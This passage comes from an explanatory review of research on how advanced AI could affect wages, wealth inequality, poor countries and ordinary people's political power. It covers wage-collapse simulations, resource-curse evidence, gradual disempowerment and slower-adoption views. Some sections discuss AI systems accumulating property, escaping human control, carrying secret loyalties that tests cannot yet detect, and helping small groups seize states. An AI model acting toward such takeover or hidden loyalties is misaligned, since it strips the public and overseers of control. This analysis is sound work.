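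Saving works in the other direction, since new capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
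| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the final wage is about 64% below the starting one. The fourth scenario supports Korinek's point in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives. Wages recover in that scenario once savers have built enough capital to make workers scarce again, but this takes nine years, and many workers would have mortgages to pay in the meantime. The dates of 5 and 20 years come from a guess by the AI researcher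 Geoffrey Hinton, so the simulations are informative about the order of events but not their timing.

The effects could be much milder over the next few years. In each scenario to 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay in cognitive (office-type) occupations grows more slowly than it would without AI, and pay in other occupations grows faster.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that wages have a ceiling once machines can do every kind of work. If an AI system can do an accountant's job for $6 an hour in computing costs, no firm will pay an accountant more than that. The wage for any skill can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to copy it. Wages don't fall to zero, because a person who does a job frees computing capacity for other uses. People might keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, but the same ceiling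 would apply to their wages. Since computing capacity keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income tends towards zero.

Labour could keep a large share of income for years after AI had learned every job, if a machine needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a single human brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If machines needed much less computation than brains, labour's share would fall sooner.

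But Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than they were before AI. He reasons that workers could always move as a group to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must be paying them at least that much to stay. Some occupations would still lose, because pay for a skill drops at once if AI learns the last task that made it scarce.

This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result, because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing capacity, where workers have only their own skill. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already earn more because they have machines to work with. In their model, too, the final wage equals what people would earn with no machines. Restrepo's result matters less for today's workers, who couldn't take the farmland, lorries and office buildings into his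 zone unless they owned them. The owners might earn more by renting them to the AI economy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production needs other scarce inputs, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Korinek and Suh find that such inputs can seriously damage wages. When they add minerals that earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

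Scarce land would also affect what a wage could buy. If computing became very cheap, the ceiling on wages could fall below the cost of food and rent, and people with nothing to sell but their labor would need support however fast the economy grew.

### Who owns the capital

Trammell and Patel base their argument on the fact that wealth in America is distributed more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half owns 1%.

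If everyone held their wealth in one fund that owned all the capital in the country, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips or robots, and the very rich won't bid up its price as they might the price of a beautiful beach. Shares should gain much more value, especially stakes in young AI companies.

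They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, which is what a country would have if 5% of its people shared all the income equally and the other 95% got nothing. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, and a government could make after-tax incomes much more equal.

Inequality would stay at 0.95 only if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year on them. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the other, and after a century it is more than 1,100 times as rich. In today's economy, accumulation on that scale would push down returns and raise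 wages, which would help everyone else catch up, but this wouldn't happen under full automation.

People without capital would also lose other ways of catching up. Today a founder with a good idea can become richer than the heirs to an old fortune, but in an automated economy AI systems would start the new companies and the owners of those systems would keep the profits. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to rely more on trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money.

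The rich may also earn higher returns, as large American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. One reason is that much of the growth happens in private companies, which most small investors can't buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value and firms don't want to reveal. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have even less reason to pay for a public listing to reach everyone else's small savings.

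This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, and Trammell has since softened it. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), he said that well over 80% of the value of American companies above a very small size is still publicly traded, and guessed that buying a share of the whole market would get easier. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. But the wealth gap between the two families in the example widens even though they earn the same return, so open markets would slow the growth of inequality without stopping it. They also wouldn't help people who have no savings to invest.

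### What would happen to poor countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Foreign firms brought equipment and know-how to workers who had lacked both, and output per worker jumped. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, poor countries can't catch up this way once firms no longer need their workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

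Suppose one country has $10,000 of capital per person, another has $300,000, and both amounts grow by 10% a year. After 20 years they have about $67,000 and $2 million. People in the first country are far richer than before but still have a thirtieth as much as people in the second. This assumes the first country gets through the transition without trouble, which is doubtful if it loses its export jobs before it has built up much capital.

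Some countries could live off oil or minerals. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states for the oil there, not the workforce. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Amodei's hope for data centres in Africa therefore depends on who would own them.

Trammell advises poor countries to buy shares in the world economy now, through a national fund or subsidies for their citizens. He argues that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, returns should be very high and even small savings will be worth a lot. At 30% a year, $100 would become about $1,400 in ten years. However, Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so even $100 each would cost its government over $20 billion. The resulting $1,400 per person would also replace only a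 small part of a lifetime's wages.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described a better outcome in the same interview. If AI turns out like electricity, most of the benefit would go to the companies and people who use it. Free models a few months behind the best would then give Nigerian firms nearly the same tools as American ones. He said mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians skipped the older systems. But mobile banking made Nigerian workers more productive, whereas under full automation firms would no longer need them.

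### How far labour's share would fall

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share will approach 100%. He argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share can reach zero only if people become worthless in every task or capital grows without limit. He expects a long period in which capital gets perhaps 60% or 70% of income and ordinary economics still applies.

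Capital grows without limit only if the return on one more machine always exceeds what investors require. They want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the machine's loss in value. AI chips could lose 30% a year, mostly because better ones replace them, which would raise the required return to 33%. In the worked example with s = 2, the return on capital starts at 33% and falls towards 11% as capital grows. Investors would keep building forever if they required only 8%, but at 33% they would not add to the capital stock, and the capital share would stay at a third. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing people but also more expensive to own, and Albrecht says he doesn't know which effect will be stronger.

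His objection works against the claim that easy substitution alone must take labour's share to zero. But a chip that loses 30% of its value because a better one has appeared can still do as many calculations as before. The economy's total computing power, which is what competes with workers, may therefore keep growing even while each chip loses value quickly.

The history of computing supports Albrecht's view. Patel noted in the interview that the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. There is also recent evidence against Albrecht's view. Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better, because better AI models had given it more valuable uses. That is hard to reconcile with a steady 30% annual loss in value, but it is only one product in a period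 of intense demand.

The day after Albrecht's reply, Trammell added a note to the essay defining full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work in that state, and their wages might be very high. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the essay more bluntly in *Dos Capital* (January 2026). He sees no point in asking how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it has already done so. Albrecht's long middle period still matters, because most people now alive could spend their working lives in it. Even in that period, a 70% capital share of income would be about twice today's, and would go mainly to the people who already own most company shares.

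### Whether people would still pay for people

Ben Thompson thinks the essay's concern is misplaced. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he writes that if AI can do every job, it can also give everyone food, clothes and any service they like, so it may not matter who owns the robots. But the owners would have no commercial reason to supply people who can't pay. Mowshowitz makes this point against another critic, who wanted to leave the matter to markets. He says that even though prices would fall, anyone without enough capital would starve unless somebody gave them money.

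Thompson has a better argument about work. In 1810, 81% of American workers farmed, and two centuries later about 1% did. Workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, including his own as a podcaster. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and romance from other people, and to pay for them because a human is involved. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They assume that people in a world of plenty will still envy those who have more, so he argues they should also accept that people will still want one another's work.

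Imas has some evidence for this. In an experiment with real money, people offered much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by AI. When they learned there were 500 copies, their offers for the human print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI print didn't change. The extra value seems to come from a sense of connection with the artist, which is more encouraging for live performers than for anyone whose work reaches a mass market. Imas thinks the same preference could protect ordinary jobs. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI, but patients might still pay more to hear the result from her. He says economists don't yet have the data to tell how common this would be.

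Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if the gap in quality were large enough. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Laws could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. Trammell expects such laws to be temporary, because countries that let AI do the work would outcompete those that didn't.

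Trammell's main reply is that as people get richer, they find new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that, once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell also argues that people who never tire of machine-made goods will save the most, so their tastes will have a growing influence on demand over time. He calls this his central prediction but accepts that it could go either way.

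Saving also limits demand for human work. Under full automation, investors could build factories without hiring anyone, so only the money people spend on themselves would pay for human services. If capital owners invested half of all income and spent a third of the rest on work by people, labour would get about 17% of national income, compared with about 60% today. In an economy ten times as large, total wages would still be nearly three times what they are now. Thompson could therefore be right that most people would have paid work even if Trammell and Patel are right that the owners would get nearly everything else.

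### Whether the owners would keep their property

Trammell and Patel's conclusion also depends on today's property law surviving. Stratechery's Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do anything but still obeys humans and the property laws of 2025. He thinks loss of control is more realistic, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance does arrive. Mowshowitz lists assumptions the essay leaves unstated, including that humanity survives, that people remain the main owners of capital and can make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects their claims however large they grow. He says the conclusion is "basic math" if all of these hold, but he considers the resulting world absurd.

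His strongest argument starts from the essay's own premise that capital will end up with whoever saves most and invests best. A capable AI system told to maximise its returns would do both better than any human family. If the law let AI systems own property, they would come to own nearly everything. If it didn't, people would still have to make sure that the AI managing their money did what they wanted.

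Trammell and Patel answer this only in part. They say at the start that they want to see what follows from Piketty's model in an automated economy, without trying to account for every other consequence of advanced AI. Their conclusion is therefore no more probable than the assumptions behind it. But workers wouldn't regain their wages if the assumptions about property failed. Someone who owned a million dollars of shares might lose them to the state, an armed group or AI systems, and a bookkeeper with no job and no shares would depend on whoever had taken over.

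Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would be bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel thinks such gaps would be hard to justify. Their views are closer in practice than they seem, because in an economy that rich a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. Mowshowitz doubts that voters who had lost all economic and military power could make the owners pay it.

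## The case that ordinary people would lose political power

Even a small tax on the owners of capital works only if someone can make them pay it. Voters can do that today, and most optimists assume they will continue to. Pessimists reply that votes have influence partly because governments and employers need the people who cast them. If machines ended that need, people might keep the right to vote but lose most of the influence it gives them.

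### The leverage argument

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the fullest version of this argument. Laine, who co-wrote *Positive visions for AI* under the name L Rudolf L, had raised the worry there in passing. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. The argument runs as follows:

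1. Rulers and firms have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed their work, their taxes and their military service.
2. Abundant AI would remove most of that need.
3. Rulers and firms would then have a weaker incentive to look after people.
4. Nothing else, such as elections, law or conscience, would be strong enough to make up the difference.

The first three premises show only that an incentive would weaken. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, so the argument needs the fourth premise to show that a weaker incentive would lead to a real loss of power. Most of the replies are objections to that premise.

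A government that builds a school today can expect decades of income tax from its pupils. If machines generated nearly all of the country's income, the school would add almost nothing to tax revenue, and the government would have one less reason to fund it. Similarly, software companies offer engineers high salaries and free meals because rivals could hire them away, and the companies would stop if AI replaced them.

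Much historical evidence supports the first premise. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, draws on research suggesting that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Drago and Laine point to the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could afford the best weapons, and that class ruled. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became less concentrated.

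But people have often been needed without gaining any power from it. Plantation owners depended entirely on their slaves' work and got it by whipping them, and feudal lords took as much as they could from the peasants they needed. Being needed gives workers power only when they can refuse to work, move away or join a rival, so the first premise holds in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. That narrower claim still covers the citizens of today's democracies, who can do all three.

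The second premise depends on how far automation goes. A country with abundant AI but few robots would still need nurses, builders and infantry, and those workers could still strike. One way to watch for the change is to track where government revenue comes from. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have begun if rich countries come to depend on AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil.

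Like Trammell and Patel, they expect newcomers to lose the chance of overtaking the rich, and they add that AI would make talent easier to buy. Until now, money alone has been a surprisingly poor way to get it. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had better people and far outdid it. Once AI matched the best engineers, a rich owner could run a thousand copies of it.

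### What oil did to governments

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. Such states are the closest thing to a test of the third premise, because their rulers need productive citizens less.

The modern debate grew quickly after Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments keep taxes low and buy loyalty, it paid for stronger security forces, and growth from oil did not move people into the educated, specialised jobs that seem to help democracy. All three are easy to imagine in an economy that runs on AI.

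Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because no other industry can survive there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800. As resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to decline in eight and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Statistical tests on a much larger set of countries also found no sign that resource income harms democracy.

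Andersen and Ross (2014) reworked the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record predates oil states. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth per person.

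They also found a flaw in the comparison of each country with its own past, which ignores how much countries without oil changed over the same period. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Andersen used their opponents' data and models, which makes the result more convincing. The effect is modest. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change begins in 1980, and by nearly five points if it begins in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy within the oil-producing countries after 1984. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross wrote that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian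 governments last longer, but he did not extend this claim to other minerals.

Andersen and Ross think oil began to protect dictators because governments nationalised the industry, though they say they can't prove it. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource harms democracy when the ruler gets the money. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, so the same danger would grow if a state took over those companies or came to depend on taxing them.

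Some oil-rich autocrats have also treated their people much better than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and each had a single ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain the difference by arguing that the threat of revolt pushed some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people under AI, because cheap surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

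### Norway and the vote

Norway found oil in 1969 and became one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched how the government used the money.

Norway fits a broader pattern. Andersen and Ross cite several studies finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a similar result from Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that strong democracies did not. This is the best evidence for the reply that institutions persist, and it counts directly against the fourth premise. The reply succeeds for established democracies that lose part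 of their dependence on their people.

Democracy is much less certain to survive in a country whose government no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labor. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norwegians staff its ministries, run its hospitals and serve in its army, so a government that turned on them would soon stop working. No democracy has ever been without that protection. Established institutions are not always enough either. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades after 1958, until an elected president and his successor dismantled it. Only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and the evidence from oil states is discouraging for everyone else.

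While voters still have leverage, they could pass laws that guarantee them an income or a share of ownership, or that require humans to command the army. Pensioners show that having a vote can partly replace economic usefulness as a source of political power. Most have stopped working and nobody would draft them, yet many rich democracies spend more on public pensions than on schools. But pensioners have working children who also vote, and nearly every worker expects to retire, whereas a whole population without work would have no working majority to support it.

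The plan to vote early could fail because people might see little reason to demand new guarantees while they can still get them. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep rising until machines can do most tasks. A law passed in time would also need judges and police officers to enforce it later. Voting early is good advice, and it shows that people could avoid losing power, but not that they will.

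### Whether rival owners would protect people

Some people expect competition to protect ordinary people's political power. If many companies and countries had good AI, none could dictate terms, and each would have to offer customers and citizens something to win them over.

Carvalho considers the case where AI is so cheap that small firms can run it on their own computers. He agrees that no company could then coerce a country by cutting off its access to AI. But he argues that people would still lose their leverage, because competition among AI owners does not create a need for workers. If ten firms compete to sell an AI accountant, human accountants are in an even weaker position than if one firm sold it at a high price.

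He also imagines rich families leaving the market altogether. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays tax, and hires cooks and gardeners with the profit. In his scenario, the family instead uses the factory to build robots that cook, garden and grow its food. It sells nothing, so the state has nothing to tax. This argument is less convincing, because even a very rich family would struggle to make its own computer chips and medicines, and a state can tax the land and the factory whether or not the family sells anything.

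Competition between countries might make things worse. Drago and Laine argue that a state that spends heavily on people it doesn't need could fall behind one that spends everything on machines and weapons. The size of this handicap depends on how rich the country is. Suppose one country grows by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, while a second diverts 2% of that growth to keeping its citizens comfortable and so grows by 17.64%. After 50 years, the second country's economy would be only about 14% smaller. A government that wanted to be generous could probably afford it once abundance had arrived, though perhaps not in the poorer and more dangerous years before.

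So competition would allow generosity without giving anyone a strong reason for it. Competition between political parties would help more, because a party out of office needs votes as long as elections decide who governs. This reply works only if elections keep that power, which the pessimists doubt.

### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry mainly that people with power would neglect people without it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the powerful could lose control as well. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand AI one decision after another because it is better at making them, until people no longer influence how society runs. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying.

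The argument starts with the economy. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in their country and pay for most of it out of wages, so businesses make mainly what ordinary people want. If people lost those wages, businesses would have much less reason to serve them. Companies would also let AI choose their suppliers and investments, because any company that waited for human managers would lose to its competitors. More and more of the economy might then consist of machines building things for other machines. People could still live comfortably, at least until they had to compete with data centres for land and energy.

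Culture has also depended on people, because an idea survives only if somebody believes it and passes it on. A sect that ruins its members tends to die out with them. Machines that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep a harmful idea in circulation without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts went into the training data of later models, and models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

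The state depends on people's work for tax revenue, and it depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks who can refuse an order. AI could take over all of this work. It could also draft laws so complicated that citizens and members of parliament would need AI to understand them. Elections might continue while elected officials decided less and less.

These parts of society check one another, which could limit the damage. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread the damage, as they did when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both politicians and the public. Fixing one part of society can also move the problem to another. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If it taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people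 no longer depend on employers, but they all depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. The payments may still be worth having, but the oil evidence suggests that this danger is real.

The account is more convincing about workers and voters losing influence than about owners losing it. A shareholder whose company is run by AI can still tell the AI to pay a dividend, and can replace it if it doesn't. The claim that every human being would lose power therefore needs more assumptions than the claim that most people would. Owners would have to become unable to understand or direct what they own, or lose out to competitors if they tried. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both could happen, but they can't point to a case where anything similar has happened.

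### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of a gradual loss of power overlook how people would resist. He finds that they include plenty of feedback that speeds the decline but almost none that slows it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

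He expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their living and to defend it against those it has pushed out. The conflict could begin before the technology is ready, because people act on what they expect. Voters who fear mass unemployment, for example, might block the technology before it causes any. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in politics caused by the mere approach of very advanced AI.

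His criticism also applies to the fourth premise of the leverage argument, since revolt is a form of pressure that doesn't depend on wages. It makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made their offence punishable by death. The screenwriters won protections because the studios couldn't make films without writers, and AI would remove that kind of leverage. Jedlička himself says that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and fix a society's path for decades.

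There is some evidence that AI already helps governments prevent revolts. According to research Carvalho cites, local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced it. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while strikes still do damage and governments still rely on human police.

People also have to notice what they are losing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would judge it by. A woman who loses her job knows it, but if AI companions slowly taught her to care less about politics, she might feel only that her interests had changed. This could happen, but the argument is hard to test, because even people's contentment could be a symptom of the change. People have also noticed cultural changes like this before. Millions of parents worry about what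 social media does to their children, even though nobody forced the children to use it.

### Seizing power without soldiers

Ordinary people could also lose power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought examine how a person or small group, such as a head of government or the leaders of an AI company, might use AI to take control of a state.

They argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Anyone who plans a coup has to worry that officers will refuse, that someone will reveal the plan, or that supporters will demand too much in return. If AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotters would have fewer people to persuade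 and reward. More people in high positions might then find the attempt worth the risk, and some might act because they feared a rival would act first.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most concerned about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. Two of the replies seem weaker under these conditions, because a constitution gives little protection against people who mean to set it aside, and voters may have no time to react. Competition among owners did little to preserve workers' leverage, but it seems valuable here, because a group can't count on winning if several others have systems as good as its own.

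AI could make a seizure of power harder. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, and unlike an army officer, it would have no family to threaten and no reason to take a bribe. This would protect the public only if outsiders could verify that training, and tests for hidden aims in AI are still unreliable. No one has yet used AI to take over a state, so the case rests on incentives rather than precedent. Replacing an army would also require robots, which may arrive later than the software. Surveillance and government administration would need much less hardware.

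### The comparison with colonialism

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes the worst case in this literature, in which the elite no longer needs everyone else and lets democracy, welfare and public schooling collapse. Most people end up in poverty, and they may not survive. He compares this outcome to what colonial rule did to indigenous societies. He presents it as a tail risk, which may be unlikely but is bad enough to plan for.

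Carvalho's comparison with colonial rule is mainly about the loss of skills and confidence. He imagines a student who reads that AI now beats 85% of human programmers and decides not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the AI will beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Firms then automate more, and children grow up with fewer working adults to learn from. He argues that something similar happened under colonial rule. Governments took land and children and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing. Communities lost skills they had kept up for thousands of years, addiction spread, and many people could neither return to the old way of life nor find a place in the new one.

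As the comparison suggests, losing a role in society can do damage that money doesn't repair. The comparison also fits the leverage argument in one respect. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers in countries such as Australia wanted land more than native labour, so they had a motive to get rid of the inhabitants. Kulveit and colleagues make a gentler version of the comparison, noting that many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more art and reach more people than ever, but have little influence over the countries they live in.

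The comparison is a poor guide to what AI will do, though. Colonial powers did much of the harm on purpose and by force, and imported diseases killed huge numbers of people. Most of the victims had no vote in the states that ruled them and no court that would take their side. They lost power first and their skills and institutions afterwards. Carvalho's scenario begins with citizens who have votes, property and legal rights, so Carvalho has to explain how they would lose these protections. Colonial history shows how badly powerless people can be treated, but it isn't evidence that the citizens of a democracy would become powerless.

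Carvalho mentions a milder example in a footnote: Japan's samurai, a hereditary warrior class. It fits better because the samurai were part of the society that stopped needing them, as today's workers would be. They lost their purpose in the nineteenth century, when conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat skilled swordsmen. The government replaced their stipends with bonds in 1876, and a samurai revolt failed the next year. Many former samurai fell into poverty, while others became officials, teachers and army officers because the new Japan still needed educated people.

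## The case that change would be slower and less extreme

Hopes of curing most diseases within ten years and fears that wages will collapse within twenty both depend on companies, hospitals and governments putting AI to work almost as fast as developers improve it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people and organisations won't adopt it that fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect its largest effects to take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They imagine a later world in which AI is far more capable than it was in 2025 and a growing part of people's work is controlling it. They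 expect mostly familiar harms, such as inequality. They call this their median forecast and put no probabilities on it.

If change is slower and less extreme, a 50-year-old accountant will probably have paid work until she retires, but an 85-year-old will probably not live to see the cures AI brings.

### From a better model to a richer economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a model can do well in tests without leading to a useful product.

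One limit on the speed of change comes from bottlenecks, the steps in a process that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a company takes 40 days to add a feature to hospital software. Programmers spend 20 days writing it, nurses test it for 10, and a safety committee takes another 10 to approve it. If AI writes the code in one day, the feature still takes 21 days. In general, if a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/[(1 − f) + f/k] times as fast. Here f is 0.5 and k is 20, so the company works 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. It could develop many features at once, but then the nurses would have more to test. To go much faster, it has to change how the hospital tests and approves software, which means persuading people who don't work for it.

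The other limit is that organisations have to rearrange themselves around a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected every machine to it. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft, but gained little. The larger benefit came from giving each machine its own motor, because factories could then be single-storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners with a working steam plant had little reason to tear it down. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, and it took about two more decades to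 reach half.

French companies seem to be adding AI to their existing work without reorganizing around it. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, though most of this use was limited or experimental. Among the users, 74% applied AI mainly in support functions such as marketing and accounts, and only 14% mainly in production. About 31% had noticed a gain in productivity. The obstacle firms mentioned most often was a lack of uses for AI.

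The survey partly supports both sides. Two-thirds of firms adopted generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, far faster than factories adopted motors. But few had changed how they make things. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains and modest job losses, but no significant fall in their selling prices. The price forecast is discouraging for optimists, who count on falling prices to help people with small incomes.

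### What the authors changed in 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a new statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think that human and organisational change will do more than AI's abilities to set the pace of the transition.

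The title refers to a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who want to slow AI down because they assume a powerful enough system would overcome every bottleneck. Other people know the bottlenecks well and want to preserve them. The statement cites resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. It calls for more work from people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

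This is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. But that essay argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic new policies, while the new statement says adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". Both claims could be true, since a society could control AI easily and still have to rebuild its schools and courts.

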